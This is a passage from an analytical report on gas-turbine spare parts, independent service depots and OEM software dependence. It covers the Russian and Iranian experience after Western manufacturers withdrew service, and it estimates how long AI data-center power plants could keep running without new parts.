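| Wärtsilä 34SG, 50SG | Wärtsilä | Ship-engine workshops | Crankshafts, controls, turbochargers |

### What the independents can do

PROENERGY in Missouri is the most important independent service company for the LM family. It describes itself as the only independent Level 4 depot in the world and has long-term contracts covering more than 120 LM turbines. Its site also has a string-test facility, where it runs the engine and generator together before delivery. The company owns and operates power plants and runs another 4 GW of plants for customers, so it has crews as well as a workshop.

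PROENERGY has performed more than 150 LM overhauls and hot-section jobs. Google's planned plant in Armstrong County could need nine or ten such jobs a year if it has 27 turbines the size of the LM2500 and runs them constantly. A few customers of that size would add a lot to PROENERGY's workload and might make it hard for the company to keep its promise to finish an overhaul in 120 days.

The company can do a great deal without buying new blades. It reconditions worn parts, overhauls fuel nozzles so their flows match to within 2%, designs some components itself, and keeps hot sections, compressor blades, pumps, starters and control units in stock. But repairing blades only postpones the need for new castings, because every blade eventually becomes too worn to repair.

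PROENERGY also sells parts that don't come from the OEM, and says they have worked well in aircraft, ships and industry. Such parts usually come through aviation, where the US regulator can approve a replacement made by another company. A turbine on the ground doesn't need that approval, so its owner and insurer decide whether to accept the part. Bearings, seals, brackets and compressor blades are easier to copy. A first-stage blade from an independent seller still has to come from a foundry that can cast single crystals. Some independents have their own foundries, such as Chromalloy, an American company that casts and repairs turbine blades. Others have to order from outside foundries, so an owner who switches to them may still have to wait for the same furnaces.

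PROENERGY's $200 million of parts comes to less than $1.7 million for each of the 120 turbines under contract, roughly the price of one LM6000 hot-section overhaul. The stock is more than enough for a normal year, when only some of the turbines need work, but it would run down quickly if new production stopped and every owner asked for parts at once.

In a shortage, advice from a firm such as VBR Turbine Partners on which parts can be used longer could help as much as a small stock of spares. But VBR can't supply a new first-stage blade unless a foundry casts it.

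### Software, manuals and contracts

A turbine owner also buys information from the manufacturer. Mitsubishi Power's long-term agreements may include software upgrades, remote monitoring, engineering support, a yearly borescope inspection, training, and a technician who works at the plant, in addition to parts and labor, according to its *Aero-Derivative Gas Turbine Services*. Mitsubishi may also guarantee that the turbine will be available for a certain share of the time, and pay damages if it isn't.

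Control software regulates the turbine's fuel flow and vane movement and determines when it trips. A turbine can normally run without a connection to its manufacturer, so losing software upgrades wouldn't stop it. But some repairs require access to the software. A new control card needs the right program and settings, and the crew may need a password to adjust the fuel schedule after replacing a combustor. A plant with backup copies and full access to the software can do this work itself. Without them, a failed circuit board can keep an otherwise working turbine out of service.

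Remote monitoring helps the owner find faults early. The manufacturer's engineers compare a turbine with hundreds of similar ones and may recognize a pattern that the local crew has never seen. If the service ends, the crew can still watch trends from the plant's sensors but loses that comparison. The loss would matter least at a site with many identical machines, where the crew can compare one with another.

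Manuals contain the clearances, bolt tensions and wear limits that a crew needs to reassemble a turbine, and a copy on site remains useful for years. Service bulletins add what the manufacturer has learned since, such as a batch of bearings that fails early or a crack that inspectors should look for. PROENERGY, an independent depot, carries out the work in these bulletins for its customers, so it too depends on the manufacturer for news of defects. An owner who stopped receiving bulletins would learn about a new defect only when it appeared in the plant's own turbines or when other owners shared their experience, as they already do through user groups such as Western Turbine Users.

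Owners have a good reason to refuse non-OEM parts that could void a warranty or an availability guarantee. Independent suppliers therefore sell fewer parts and have less money for tooling and tests. If a manufacturer stopped its service, the warranty terms would no longer matter, but independents would still need a long time to build the missing tooling.

### How the order boom affects spare parts

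Demand for gas turbines has risen much faster than the capacity to make them. In S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026), Mitsubishi Power's Javier Cavada puts demand at more than 100 GW a year, up from an average of 30 GW in the decade before the pandemic. Waiting times have grown from two years to five or more, and in mid-2026 Mitsubishi was signing contracts for delivery between 2031 and 2034. EPRI research reported by Utility Dive found that average prices rose from about $2,000 to $3,000 per kilowatt in six months.

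Cavada's figures mostly concern large turbines. In December 2025, Pandey and colleagues gave lead times of 18 to 36 months for aeroderivatives, with 12 months for some smaller turbines. A set of spare blades may arrive sooner than a complete turbine because it needs fewer scarce parts, but both need time at the same foundries. Business Report's *AI boom spins up demand for turbine makers* describes growing demand for spares as airlines and power companies keep old equipment running longer. The foundries have been able to raise their prices because they have few competitors and production takes a long time.

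Orders from data centers will increase demand for spares more than earlier orders did, because the turbines will run for more hours. A peaker that runs for 1,000 hours a year needs a new hot section after 25 years, while a turbine that runs constantly needs three in its first ten years. A hundred new LM2500s at data centers could therefore need up to 300 replacement sets of hot-section parts over ten years. Depots can refurbish some of the old parts, which reduces the number of new castings needed. The first large wave of replacements should come around 2029, when turbines that started up in 2026 will have run for about three years.

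Foundries have begun to respond. Howmet's revenue from gas turbine parts was 45% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Howmet Posts 45% Gas Turbine Revenue Growth and Claims Market Share Gains* (2026). The company attributes the growth to higher output and a larger market share, although rising prices may explain some of it. Aluminum Market Update reports that Howmet expects this business to double from about $1 billion to $2 billion a year within three to five years. At 45% a year, it would double in less than two years. Howmet's customers have asked for more than they had planned to buy, so the extra output may go into new turbines rather than spare parts.

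New alloy capacity will take longer. Argus Media expects plants that are planned or under construction to ramp up production between late 2027 and 2030. The alloy maker ATI is adding a fifth vacuum melting furnace in North Carolina. Aircraft makers, armed forces and power companies will compete for the metal.

Turbine makers are expanding too, which could make spares scarcer for a while, since each new turbine needs a full set of blades. Caterpillar plans to make 2.5 times as many turbines in 2030 as in 2024, and Siemens Energy plans to raise production from about 20 GW a year to more than 30 GW by 2028–2030. The Italian manufacturer Ansaldo Energia has returned to the American market (Patel, 2026, *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*), but its blades won't fit a Siemens or GE machine.

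Manufacturers have a reason to keep supplying spares to existing customers, because parts and service are profitable. Siemens Energy has chosen to rely more on service revenue while being cautious about new factory space. An owner with a long-term agreement is therefore likely to get blades before one who buys them only when needed.

Blade production can grow quickly once a design is established. GE Aerospace's *CFM Boosts HPT Blade Output and Repair to Meet Extended Demand* (2025) reports that CFM, a joint venture of GE Aerospace and the French company Safran, made almost two and a half times as many of its newest CFM56 jet engine blades as the year before. CFM introduced that blade in 2023, so production started from a low level. The extra blades went to airlines, which shows strong competition for these parts.

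### Can retired jet engines fill the gap?

Some American data center builders are buying refurbished jet engines because new turbines take so long to arrive, according to pv magazine's *Plugging the gas leak* (2026). GE derived the LM6000 from the CF6-80C2, an engine used on Boeing 747s and 767s. PROENERGY builds the PE6000 turbine around used CF6-80C2 cores. PROENERGY's *Depot Services* covers the PE6000, LM2500, and LM6000.

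Retired jet engines are a good source of some parts. An airline uses up one cycle of a disk's life on every flight, so the disks may be near their limit for airline use. But a disk with 1,000 cycles left would last 19 years in a turbine that starts once a week. Compressor blades, casings and shafts may also have years of life left. Not every jet part fits, because GE changed some parts for the ground version.

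The first-stage blades are the least useful part of an old engine because they are usually as worn as any other blades of that age. A converted engine therefore needs a refurbished or new hot section before it enters service, and further replacements later. Converted engines shorten the wait for a generator and add to the supply of used parts, but they also increase demand on the foundries. Airlines want the same old engines for spares, which raises the price of good ones.

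### How many spares do the campuses hold?

The turbine and engine counts given earlier for Abilene, Southaven, Shackelford County and Socrates South cover installed machines, including those in reserve. They don't show how many spare engines, blades or cylinder heads are in the storerooms.

Most of the expensive spares are probably in depots and manufacturers' warehouses, where many customers share them. Mitsubishi's long-term agreements may include a first set of spares and a yearly refill. These would normally cover routine work and common faults, but may not include turbine blades, which are also missing from the Riverview plant's list of recommended spares. Owners who can lease an engine or exchange a hot section within days have little reason to keep their own.

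A campus could stock more spares. If Google's plant in Armstrong County had 27 LM2500-sized turbines running constantly, two years' supply would be about 19 hot sections. At VBR's overhaul prices, they would cost between €10 million and €23 million. By SemiAnalysis's estimate of AI revenue, 500 MW of computers would bring in that much in one or two days. Sets made entirely of new parts would cost more. The owner could easily afford the stock, but would have to order it years before it was needed and wait behind airlines and turbine makers for the castings.

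## What happened where manufacturers withdrew their service?

Russian power companies lost Western turbine service in 2022 and 2023 but kept their engineers, and most of their foreign turbines still seem to be running. Iran has faced similar restrictions for longer and now exports turbines. Flow through Nord Stream 1, a gas pipeline from Russia to Germany, fell 60% within a week during a dispute over one overhauled engine, but the engine was probably not the real reason for the drop.

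### Nord Stream 1 and the engine in Montreal

At the Russian end of the pipeline, the Portovaya compressor station used Siemens Energy turbines to drive the compressors that pushed gas under the Baltic Sea. The largest were SGT-A65s, aeroderivatives based on a Rolls-Royce jet engine. Like the LM6000, they had to go to a depot for overhaul, which Siemens Energy did in Montreal.

In June 2022, Canada's sanctions on Russia prevented Siemens Energy from sending one engine back from Canada. Gazprom, the Russian state gas company, cut the gas flow from 167 million to 100 million cubic meters a day and blamed Siemens for failing to return turbines on time. Gazprom then announced a second cut, to 67 million, because another Siemens turbine had to be stopped due to its condition, Novaya Gazeta Europe (2022) reported.

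Canada granted an exemption in July, and the engine reached Germany, but Gazprom wouldn't accept it, arguing that the paperwork didn't protect the company from Western sanctions. Chancellor Olaf Scholz visited the engine in early August and said it could leave as soon as Russia asked for it. By then Gazprom had stopped another turbine, and the flow was down to 20% of capacity.

The gas stopped completely after a three-day maintenance break at the end of August. Gazprom said that an inspection with Siemens Energy had found an oil leak in the last working turbine. According to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Nord Stream suspended indefinitely* (2022), the oil had reached the cable connections of the speed sensors for two of the engine's shafts. A control system needs such sensors to stop a shaft that spins too fast. Gazprom also said that Siemens representatives had signed the report on the leak and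 that only a specialized workshop could repair the leak, according to TimesLIVE (2022). S&P Global (2022) reported that a Kremlin spokesman said Gazprom wasn't to blame for the lack of a backup turbine.

Siemens Energy disagreed, saying that such leaks don't normally affect a turbine and that a crew can seal them on site as part of routine maintenance, according to TASS's *Siemens Energy says no technical reasons for stopping Nord Stream operation*. It also said that nobody had hired it to do the repair, according to Cyprus Mail (2022), and that Portovaya had other turbines available. RFE/RL reported that Germany's network regulator agreed the defects were no reason to stop the pipeline. German economy minister Robert Habeck had already called Gazprom's explanation for the June cuts a pretext.

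The German view is more convincing. A company that badly needed turbines would have taken back a newly overhauled one and asked the manufacturer to seal the leak. Gazprom's legal worry had some basis, since Canada could revoke the exemption, and Siemens Energy had a reputation to protect. But the manufacturer was still offering its service, so the fall in flow is almost useless for estimating how long turbines last without that service.

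The dispute showed that when an engine is sent to a depot abroad for an overhaul, a government can block its return even after the repair is finished.

### How much of Russia's power depended on foreign turbines?

Russia's power plants are a better test because the manufacturers of their turbines left. Gustafson, a scholar of Russian energy, writes that imported GE and Siemens models made up two-thirds of the gas turbine capacity Russia installed in the decade to 2018. Most of the rest came from a joint venture between Siemens and the Russian manufacturer Power Machines.

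The Russian Energy Ministry put the country's gas turbine units at 22 GW, about 8% of its power. Of this, 13 GW had used less than half of its standard working life. Realnoe Vremya's *Ammonia has Hitachi, Alabuga — GE*, a report from a 2024 energy forum in Tatarstan, counts more than 600 foreign gas turbines in Russia, excluding Gazprom's.

Siemens left Russia in 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine. GE continued to service existing customers until June 19, 2023, when wider US sanctions took effect, according to RBC-Ukraine's *General Electric stops servicing gas turbines in Russia*. GE also cut off Russian access to its turbine monitoring system. Power Technology reported that the company confirmed it would no longer provide engineering services in the country.

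GE's turbines had a capacity of 5 GW and were part of power units totaling 8 GW, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Russia* (2023). Most of the difference comes from steam turbines that run on the gas turbines' exhaust heat. If a gas turbine stops, the steam turbine it supplies normally stops too.

The most advanced GE machine was a 405 MW turbine in Kazan that started up in 2017. Yury Melnikov, an independent analyst, said that Russian manufacturers had no plans to build anything comparable, but that Kazan could get electricity from neighboring regions.

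### Resting the turbines

In 2022 the Russian government gave owners of foreign turbines a way to reduce wear on them. An owner could report each month that a turbine needed to be spared, according to Interfax's *Mechanism to preserve resources of foreign power turbines not extended* (2025). The System Operator, which runs the national grid, then started that turbine last, when the area was short of power. In return, the owner gave up as much as 10% of its payments for keeping the capacity available.

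The scheme expired on January 1, 2025. Fyodor Opadchy, the head of the System Operator, said that few companies had asked to extend it, and he concluded that the situation was neither critical nor getting worse. Interfax does not report how much capacity owners idled in total. The small number of requests suggests that most owners expected to keep their turbines working, although the loss of income may have discouraged some from asking.

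### What Russian crews repaired

Unipro, which owns 11.3 GW of power plants, created its own repair center after GE refused to service its turbines in 2023. At the end of that year, the center's engineers assessed the GE turbines at Surgut and extended their operation until the next full inspection. According to Interfax's *Unipro sees General Electric refuse to service CCGT power units in 2023*, Unipro also looked for contractors to refurbish the parts in its warehouse and arranged for Russian factories to make spares it had previously imported. These steps allowed Unipro to prepare for a full inspection of one unit at Shatura in 2024 and two at Surgut in 2025.

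Another repair involved an LM6000, one of the two main aeroderivative turbines at AI campuses. The turbine belongs to a power plant in Voronezh owned by Quadra, a subsidiary of the state nuclear company Rosatom. According to Rosatom's *Впервые предприятием «Росатома» на основе отечественных технологий проведен средний ремонт* (2025), this was the first mid-life repair of such a turbine in Russia done without the manufacturer.

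Quadra's engineers spent about a year on the project. They worked out which parts they could save, found Russian partners, developed repair methods and protective coatings, and replaced or restored more than 500 components before reassembling and balancing the engine. It was running again by late February 2025, 20 months after GE's withdrawal. By comparison, PROENERGY, the American depot, promises a major overhaul of an LM6000 within 120 days.

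At that point, Rosatom was still considering whether Russian factories could make the most critical parts, so any new ones in the Voronezh engine probably came from old stock or from abroad. The press release doesn't mention how many hours the engine had run or how long the repaired blades should last.

By January 2026, Rosatom said its service center had completely replaced GE and Siemens. The center did almost 100 jobs in 2025, from borescope inspections to major repairs, and needed fewer unplanned repairs than before, according to www1.ru's *General Electric and Siemens gas turbine repair mastered at Rosatom* (2026). Rosatom published no failure rates with its claims. Five months later, the same Rosatom unit was looking for a contractor to replace old GE turbines at a plant in Belgorod for almost 6 billion rubles (about $70 million). Belgorod is close to the Ukrainian border and has been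 under attack, so wear may not be the only reason for replacing the turbines.

Some owners waited much longer for repairs. In August 2026 a power plant in Vladivostok sent a 45 MW LM6000 to a Russian workshop for a mid-life repair. The plant's director said in EnergyLand's *ТЭЦ «Восточная» вывела в ремонт газотурбинную установку* that sanctions had previously made servicing the turbine impossible. The contractor planned to take the engine apart, repair the combustor and high-pressure turbine, and test the blades in a laboratory to decide whether to reinstall them.

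GE had withdrawn just over three years earlier. A turbine in constant use would have run for about 27,000 hours in that time, slightly more than the usual 25,000 between hot-section replacements. EnergyLand doesn't give this turbine's actual hours, which may have been far fewer.

Siemens turbines were easier to service at first because the staff and workshop of Siemens's former joint venture with Power Machines, near St. Petersburg, remained available. The venture stayed in business under the name STGT, with the power company Inter RAO as a partner. www1.ru's *Russia has mastered its F-class turbine blades* (2026) reports that STGT now services 34 large turbines in Russia and Belarus, up from 31 in 2021. Its workshop restored about 4,500 parts in 2025, including turbine blades and the heat-resistant tiles that line combustors.

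STGT seems to be keeping up with major inspections. In June 2026 it signed a six-year contract for three Siemens turbines in Nyagan, in western Siberia, which includes one major inspection per turbine, according to www1.ru (2026). If all 34 turbines needed one every six years, STGT would have to do five or six a year. It did five in 2023, according to tek-all.ru's *The STGT company in 2023 increased its production load* (2023), and nine in 2025. A second company, ГЭХ Сервис газовых турбин (GEH Gas Turbine Service), reports another 20 major inspections between 2021 and 2023.

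### New blades and new turbines

Russian companies have also had to learn to make new blades. In 2025, about three years after Siemens left, STGT installed blades made to its own design documentation in F-class turbines at two power plants. F-class turbines are a generation of large machines that each produce roughly 300 MW. STGT's service director said the blades had proved reliable in later inspections. The Nyagan contract includes three new sets of blades, so the company evidently expects to make more.

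Other firms have had more trouble. Amcor, a Moscow company that services turbines, carried out major repairs on three 25 MW turbines in 2023 and planned a repair plant in Tatarstan costing 350 million rubles, about $4 million. But it couldn't agree on a partnership with a local foundry and turned to foundries in other former Soviet states. Those foundries had produced the first sample castings by 2024. An executive at Tatenergo, a power company in the region, told the forum that restoring old blades wasn't enough and that the company also wanted new hot-section parts.

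Trade in turbines and parts therefore didn't stop completely. Russia's industry minister, Anton Alikhanov, nevertheless says that the country can no longer import foreign turbines or spares. Рассейкина (2026), in *В России осваивают полный цикл производства и ремонта импортных турбин*, reports a television interview in which he said that engineers analyze the composition of the original parts and work out how to manufacture them. He said that nearly the whole range is covered and that the remaining gaps should close in the next few years. As the minister responsible for the program, he has good reason to call it a success, but even he acknowledged gaps more than four years after the invasion.

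Replacing the foreign machines is also slow. Russia planned to build seven gas turbines in 2026, and four deliveries were late by June, according to www1.ru's *Replacement of General Electric Turbines in Russia Stalls* (2026). Production is supposed to reach 12 a year by 2029. Power Machines has missed its deadlines for 30 of its 36 contracted turbines, an Energy Ministry official said in Kommersant's *Минэнерго сообщило о задержке поставок 30 турбин «Силовыми машинами»* (2026). Steam turbines were up to two years late, so generating companies gave up on 2 GW of modernization projects. Alikhanov had blamed earlier delays on sanctions against the manufacturers themselves.

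The new Russian turbines are ready to run about 70% of the time, compared with 95% for foreign ones, because they need servicing more often and take longer to repair, according to www1.ru (2026). At those rates, an owner would need 36% more capacity to have the same amount ready on average. The figures come from a report on a meeting where power companies asked for relief from fines for breakdowns, so the companies had an incentive to stress the problem. But Opadchy agreed that many plants had very high failure rates just after receiving new equipment.

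It is difficult to tell how much electricity Russia has lost because Western service ended, since Ukrainian attacks on power plants obscure any gradual decline in the turbines. In 2024 the System Operator forecast a possible shortage of 1.6 GW by 2030, rising to 4.2 GW by 2042, and bne IntelliNews (2024) linked this partly to the loss of foreign turbine technology. Stanovych (2026), in *Russia calls its power grid stable but prepares for plant failures*, reported that by December 2026 the Energy Ministry was preparing for plant failures with mobile generators and stockpiles of equipment, but that it named sabotage in its draft decree as a direct cause of lost output.

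### Iran and MAPNA

Iran had much longer to prepare. MAPNA, the country's largest builder of power plants, began in 1993 as a general contractor. From 2001 it acquired licenses and technology for gas turbines, steam turbines, and their blades and vanes. In May 2019, 18 years after the first licenses, MAPNA said that it had designed and produced every component of one gas turbine, the MGT-40, according to Otagh Iran Online's *Iran, self-sufficient in power plant construction* (2019).

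Sanctions twice cut MAPNA off from newer Siemens designs. Siemens suspended its Iranian business in 2010, according to Turbomachinery Magazine, and returned in March 2016 after an agreement on Iran's nuclear program had eased the sanctions. It then licensed MAPNA to make F-class turbines, and the two companies planned to supply more than 20 over the following decade, according to FluxEnergie's *Siemens signs wide-ranging energy agreements with MAPNA Group of Iran*. Siemens had delivered two F-class turbines to a power station at Bandar Abbas before the United States reimposed sanctions in 2018.

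MAPNA continued on its own and produced the MGT-75, which Press TV (2025), an Iranian state broadcaster, presented as a domestic design. The turbine appeared about nine years after the Siemens license and seven years after the sanctions returned. MAPNA's engineers already had 15 years of experience with licensed turbines and two complete Siemens machines in the country to learn from, although Press TV credits the broken agreement with prompting self-reliance.

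MAPNA's MGT-70 has a similar history. *Why Iran's Gas Turbine Export to Russia Marks Strategic Shift* (Kesic, 2025) describes it as a reverse-engineered version of the Siemens V94.2, an older and cooler-running turbine. Given MAPNA's earlier licenses, its engineers probably didn't have to work everything out from finished parts. MAPNA has exported the MGT-70 to Iraq and Syria, and in September 2025 it delivered one to Russia to replace a Siemens machine, according to *Iran delivers high efficiency gas turbines to Russia* (Aris, 2025).

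These dates help estimate how long it takes to build a turbine industry, but not how fast Iran's existing turbines deteriorated when Siemens left. The country has had frequent power cuts, but fuel shortages, drought and low investment have all contributed to them.

### The cases compared

| Case | Support lost | Time to first visible loss | Size of loss | Workaround |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nord Stream 1 | June 2022: engine held in Canada | Days or weeks, cause disputed | Flow down 60% in June, 80% by August, 100% in September | Canadian exemption, which Gazprom didn't use |
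| Russia, Siemens turbines | 2022 | Some resting possible from 2022; no critical shortage by January 2025 | No reliable total | Former joint venture, restored parts, new Russian blades |
| Russia, GE turbines | June 2023 | Monitoring lost at once; no critical shortage by January 2025 | No reliable total; one LM6000 went without service until August 2026 | Owners' repair centers, old stock, castings from nearby countries |
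| Iran | 2010, and again in 2018 | Unknown | Unknown; own large turbine took seven years after second cutoff | Earlier licenses, domestic factories, copied designs |

### Would an AI campus do as well?

The Voronezh repair is encouraging for a campus with LM6000s because it shows that skilled people can rebuild one without GE. But Quadra had the backing of Rosatom and several industrial partners, and a typical power plant crew has no furnace for restoring blades or equipment for coating them. If only GE Vernova withdrew, an American campus would be better off than the Russian plants were, because it could turn to PROENERGY or another independent depot. Even a good on-site crew could not do the depots' work if they closed too.

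Russian owners also had almost 16 months after the invasion to look for parts and contractors before GE left. Many of their turbines had most of their working life left, and the national grid got about 90% of its power from other sources, so the System Operator could have a worn turbine shut down while other plants supplied its customers. The Shackelford County site has no grid connection, so its operators could shut down more engines than they have in reserve only by cutting the load, for example by switching off some of the computers.

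Campus turbines are also smaller. Large power stations have a few very big turbines, which made it worthwhile for STGT to develop blades for them, but each type of turbine at a campus would need its own development work. A workshop for smaller machines is still possible. Energotechservice's *Gas turbine engines remanufacturing* describes a Russian company's plan to rebuild turbines of 5 to 32 MW, with the first engines due in February 2025 and a full set of tools and test benches by the end of that year. The company also services Jenbacher engines.

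Russia and Iran also kept their mines, foundries, universities and foreign trade. A campus that lost its manufacturer over a contract dispute would still have an industrial economy around it, but if it lost its suppliers in a general collapse, or because people were deliberately trying to shut it down, it would have only its crew, its storeroom and the parts already in its machines.

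## How long could a skilled crew keep a plant running without new parts?

If parts deliveries stopped, a skilled crew could probably keep a nine-turbine plant at full load for one and a half to three years, and at part load for several years more. The time depends mainly on how worn the turbines are at the start and how often they break in ways the crew can't repair. No data center is known to have tried it. The best evidence comes from the US Navy, which has used LM2500 gas turbines since the 1970s and leaves each one in its ship until it needs work that nobody can do on board.

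### The Navy's LM2500s

The Navy adopted this policy because lifting an engine out through a ship's air intake requires special tooling and a crane on shore, and because a ship with four engines can carry out most missions with three. *Removals for Cause* (Driscoll, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) reports 844 removals between 1975 and 2010, and by 2010 the Navy had 400 of these engines. Specialists from shore decided whether an engine had to come out, and the Navy's depot checked their reasons when the engine arrived.

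An LM2500 has two parts that can be removed separately, and the Navy often replaces only one of them. The gas generator consists of the compressor, the combustor and the high-pressure turbine, and the power turbine sits behind it. The 844 removals included 535 gas generators and 309 power turbines. Of the Navy's two kinds of gas generator, the older has high-pressure turbine blades joined in pairs, while the single-shank kind, introduced in 1986, has separate blades.

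| Average running hours at removal | 1975–1989 | 1990–1999 | 2000–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired-blade gas generator | 9,214 | 21,314 | 33,455 |
| Single-shank gas generator | – | 11,197 (from 1986) | 12,525 |
| Power turbine | 11,784 | 23,005 | 34,295 |

In the early years, the Navy removed many gas generators because of failed bearings or damaged high-pressure turbine blades. Both causes became rare as it improved the bearings and learned how long the blades last. It removed other gas generators because of broken compressor blades, strong vibration, or adjustable vanes seized by corrosion. Wear caused 58 of 95 power turbine removals before 1990 but only 9 of 58 after 2000. Of the later removals, 12 were because of vibration and 16 were for administrative reasons, such as a ship's retirement.

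Corrosion in the turbine was much slower than the Navy had expected. According to *Design and Maintenance Issues of Being Able to Repair Marine Gas Turbines*, planners thought it would force an engine out of service after about 3,000 hours. Most of the work was on accessories, compressors, combustors and vibration problems.

### Why a data center can't copy the Navy's figures

Navy engines mostly run at part load. Driscoll and colleagues found that these engines spent more than half their lives below 16,000 horsepower, or about 12 MW, whereas industrial LM2500s generally run at more than 90% of their maximum power. The Navy's hot sections therefore ran cooler, but its crews changed engine speed every four hours on average, which caused wear that a steady load wouldn't.

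The Navy also used new parts. Its technicians replace the first-stage compressor blades every 10,000 hours because worn pads had caused some blades to break and wreck everything downstream. They can also open a power turbine to tighten its blades, replace the frame between the two turbines, and balance a vibrating compressor by adding weights. A crew with no deliveries could balance the compressor, but would need a stock of blades and frames for the other work.

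The averages also leave out every engine that was still running. A six-month deployment usually adds only 1,500 to 2,000 hours (Thompson and Wainscott, 2002, *Systematic Evaluation of U.S. Navy LM2500 Gas Turbine Condition*), so few engines could have reached 33,000 hours by 1989. Engines removed before then had to be fairly new, which kept the average low, so part of the later rise comes from the fleet getting older. The same effect may explain some of the poor result for the single-shank gas generators.

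That result is still relevant to data centers. Combined Cycle Journal reports that at a 2024 user meeting, the depot TransCanada Turbines discussed converting LM2500s to single-shank blades, so many industrial engines may have them.

The Navy put the fleet-wide mean time between removals in 2010 at 23,750 hours for gas generators and 27,345 hours for power turbines. Both are close to GE Vernova's standard 25,000 hours for a hot section, so 25,000 hours is a reasonable estimate for a turbine that gets no new parts. In a good case, the turbine would run for 50,000 hours. Some owners' hot-section parts have lasted nearly that long, according to Combined Cycle Journal's *2025 WTUI Recap*, and GE sells an LM2500 upgrade designed to reach it.

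### Overdue turbines in Nigeria

Turbines can also run long past their inspection dates, though not well. *Impact analysis of field maintenance practices on reliability metrics* (Okirie, Saturday and colleagues, 2025) covers five GE Frame 5 turbines of 20 to 25 MW at a Nigerian oil and gas facility from 2011 to 2022. The most neglected turbine received two of its 13 recommended combustor inspections, one of its four hot-section inspections and neither of its two major inspections.

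The turbine still ran for about 67,800 hours in those 12 years, or 65% of the time. But it failed 119 to 139 times a year, about once every 43 running hours, and each repair took about a day. Okirie and colleagues give 63 to 74 hours between failures because they also count the hours when the turbine was stopped. A turbine at the same site that had three hot-section inspections and one major inspection ran 95% of the time and failed 26 to 43 times a year.

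The neglected turbine may have been in worse condition from the start, so skipped inspections may not explain the whole difference. The Frame 5 is also a sturdy heavy-duty design, and the site could still get parts. But the case suggests that a turbine overdue for inspection may work only two-thirds of the time and need a lot of work from its crew. A plant with nine turbines, each available 65% of the time, would have about six available on an average day.

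### Pooling the hours of nine turbines

The earlier example from Pandey and colleagues had nine 30 MW turbines, seven of which ran at a time to supply 200 MW. If operators share the running time among all nine, the plant's endurance is

years = (number of turbines × hours left in each) ÷ (number running × 8,760)

Nine new turbines, each good for 25,000 hours of running, provide 225,000 hours in total. Running seven at a time uses up those hours in 3.7 years (225,000 ÷ 7 ≈ 32,100 hours). If the data center cuts its load so that four turbines are enough, the same hours last 6.4 years.

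| Turbines at the start | Seven running (200 MW) | Four running (about 114 MW) |
|---|---|---|
| New, 25,000 hours each | 3.7 years | 6.4 years |
| New, 50,000 hours each | 7.3 years | 12.8 years |
| Half worn, 12,500 hours left in each | 1.8 years | 3.2 years |
| New, 25,000 hours each, plus two new spare engines | 4.5 years | 7.8 years |

Each spare engine adds about five months of running at full load. A spare hot section adds the same amount if the rest of the engine is sound, and it costs much less. With nine spare hot sections in stock when deliveries stopped, the plant could run for 7.3 years instead of 3.7.

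How long the plant can keep running also depends on how the operators divide the hours among the turbines. If they ran the same seven turbines until those wore out and kept the other two in reserve, the plant would drop to two turbines after 2.9 years. Sharing the hours equally would keep it at full output for longer, but all nine turbines would wear out at about the same time, leaving the plant with little capacity.

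A fleet of mixed ages can't sustain full load for as long as its average age suggests. Suppose the nine turbines have 2,500, 5,000, 7,500, and so on up to 22,500 hours left. The average is 12,500, as in the half-worn fleet, but the plant can supply 200 MW for only 1.4 years instead of 1.8, because a newer turbine can't do the work of two machines at once. Four turbines would still have some life left at that point, so the output would decline in steps.

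### Turbines that break before they wear out

Some engines fail long before their parts reach their service limits. Combined Cycle Journal's *Western Turbine Users (WTUI)* describes an engine with 33,000 running hours that lost the top half of a compressor blade 400 hours after an overhaul. A small pit on one side of the blade had joined a small crack on the other.

Combined Cycle Journal's *WTUI* gives failure rates for 2009 to 2013 from Strategic Power Systems' reliability database. Among engines in constant use, LM2500s averaged more than 116,000 running hours per forced engine removal, and LM6000s averaged 72,769 running hours per failure that sent them to a depot.

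The LM5000, an aeroderivative that GE no longer made, did far worse, with only about 14,000 hours between forced removals. By then a single company, Air New Zealand Gas Turbines, supplied all its parts. Around 50 LM5000s were in service when the article appeared, and Combined Cycle Journal later reported that only 28 were still running at the end of 2022. The LM5000s were old (one had run about 200,000 hours), and the failure rate is based on a small number of removals, but they are still a useful pessimistic case for a fleet whose manufacturer has stopped supporting it.

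Suppose these failures happen at random while a turbine is running and the crew can't repair any of them. With seven turbines running, each failing at the LM6000's rate, the plant loses one about every 14 months (72,769 ÷ 7 = 10,400 hours). It can carry the full load after losing two turbines but not after losing a third, no matter how many hours the remaining six have left. The table shows the average time the plant could supply 200 MW, given both wear and failures.

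| Hours between failures that the crew can't repair | Half worn, 12,500 hours left | New, 25,000 hours each | New, 50,000 hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| No such failures | 1.8 years | 3.7 years | 7.3 years |
| 116,000 (LM2500) | 1.7 years | 3.1 years | 4.8 years |
| 72,769 (LM6000) | 1.6 years | 2.7 years | 3.4 years |
| 14,000 (LM5000) | 8 months | 8 months | 8 months |

The range of one and a half to three years comes from the two middle rows, for turbines with parts that last 25,000 hours. Most of that spread is due to the turbines' starting age. At the LM5000's failure rate, age hardly matters because the third turbine fails long before wear becomes a problem. Doubling the parts' life adds 3.7 years if there are no failures, but only about nine months at the LM6000's failure rate.

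With four turbines running at a time, the plant can lose five before its output drops. New turbines with 25,000-hour parts would then last about 5.4 years at the LM6000's failure rate and 2.4 years at the LM5000's.

The LM2500 and LM6000 rates come from owners who overhauled their engines on schedule. An overdue engine would probably fail more often, so the 50,000-hour column is the least reliable. The crew could repair some failures that owners normally send to a depot, which would lengthen all these times.

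### Small parts and transformers

Most stops have simpler causes. In 2013, owners of more than 100 LM2500s reported 477 forced outages to the same database, or fewer than five per engine. Valves that control the fuel gas were the most common cause, followed by faults in the control system. On average, these outages lasted less than five hours. But in eight cases the fix was a new input or output card for the controls, which a crew can install quickly only if the site has a spare.

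A plant without deliveries would steadily use up its cards, valves and sensors. At user meetings, GE's engineers advised LM6000 owners to stock check valves for the cooling air and a spare pump for the mechanism that moves the compressor vanes. If the plant had a few years' supply of these parts, small faults would probably not determine how long it lasts. When the supply ran out, the crew would have to take parts from idle turbines.

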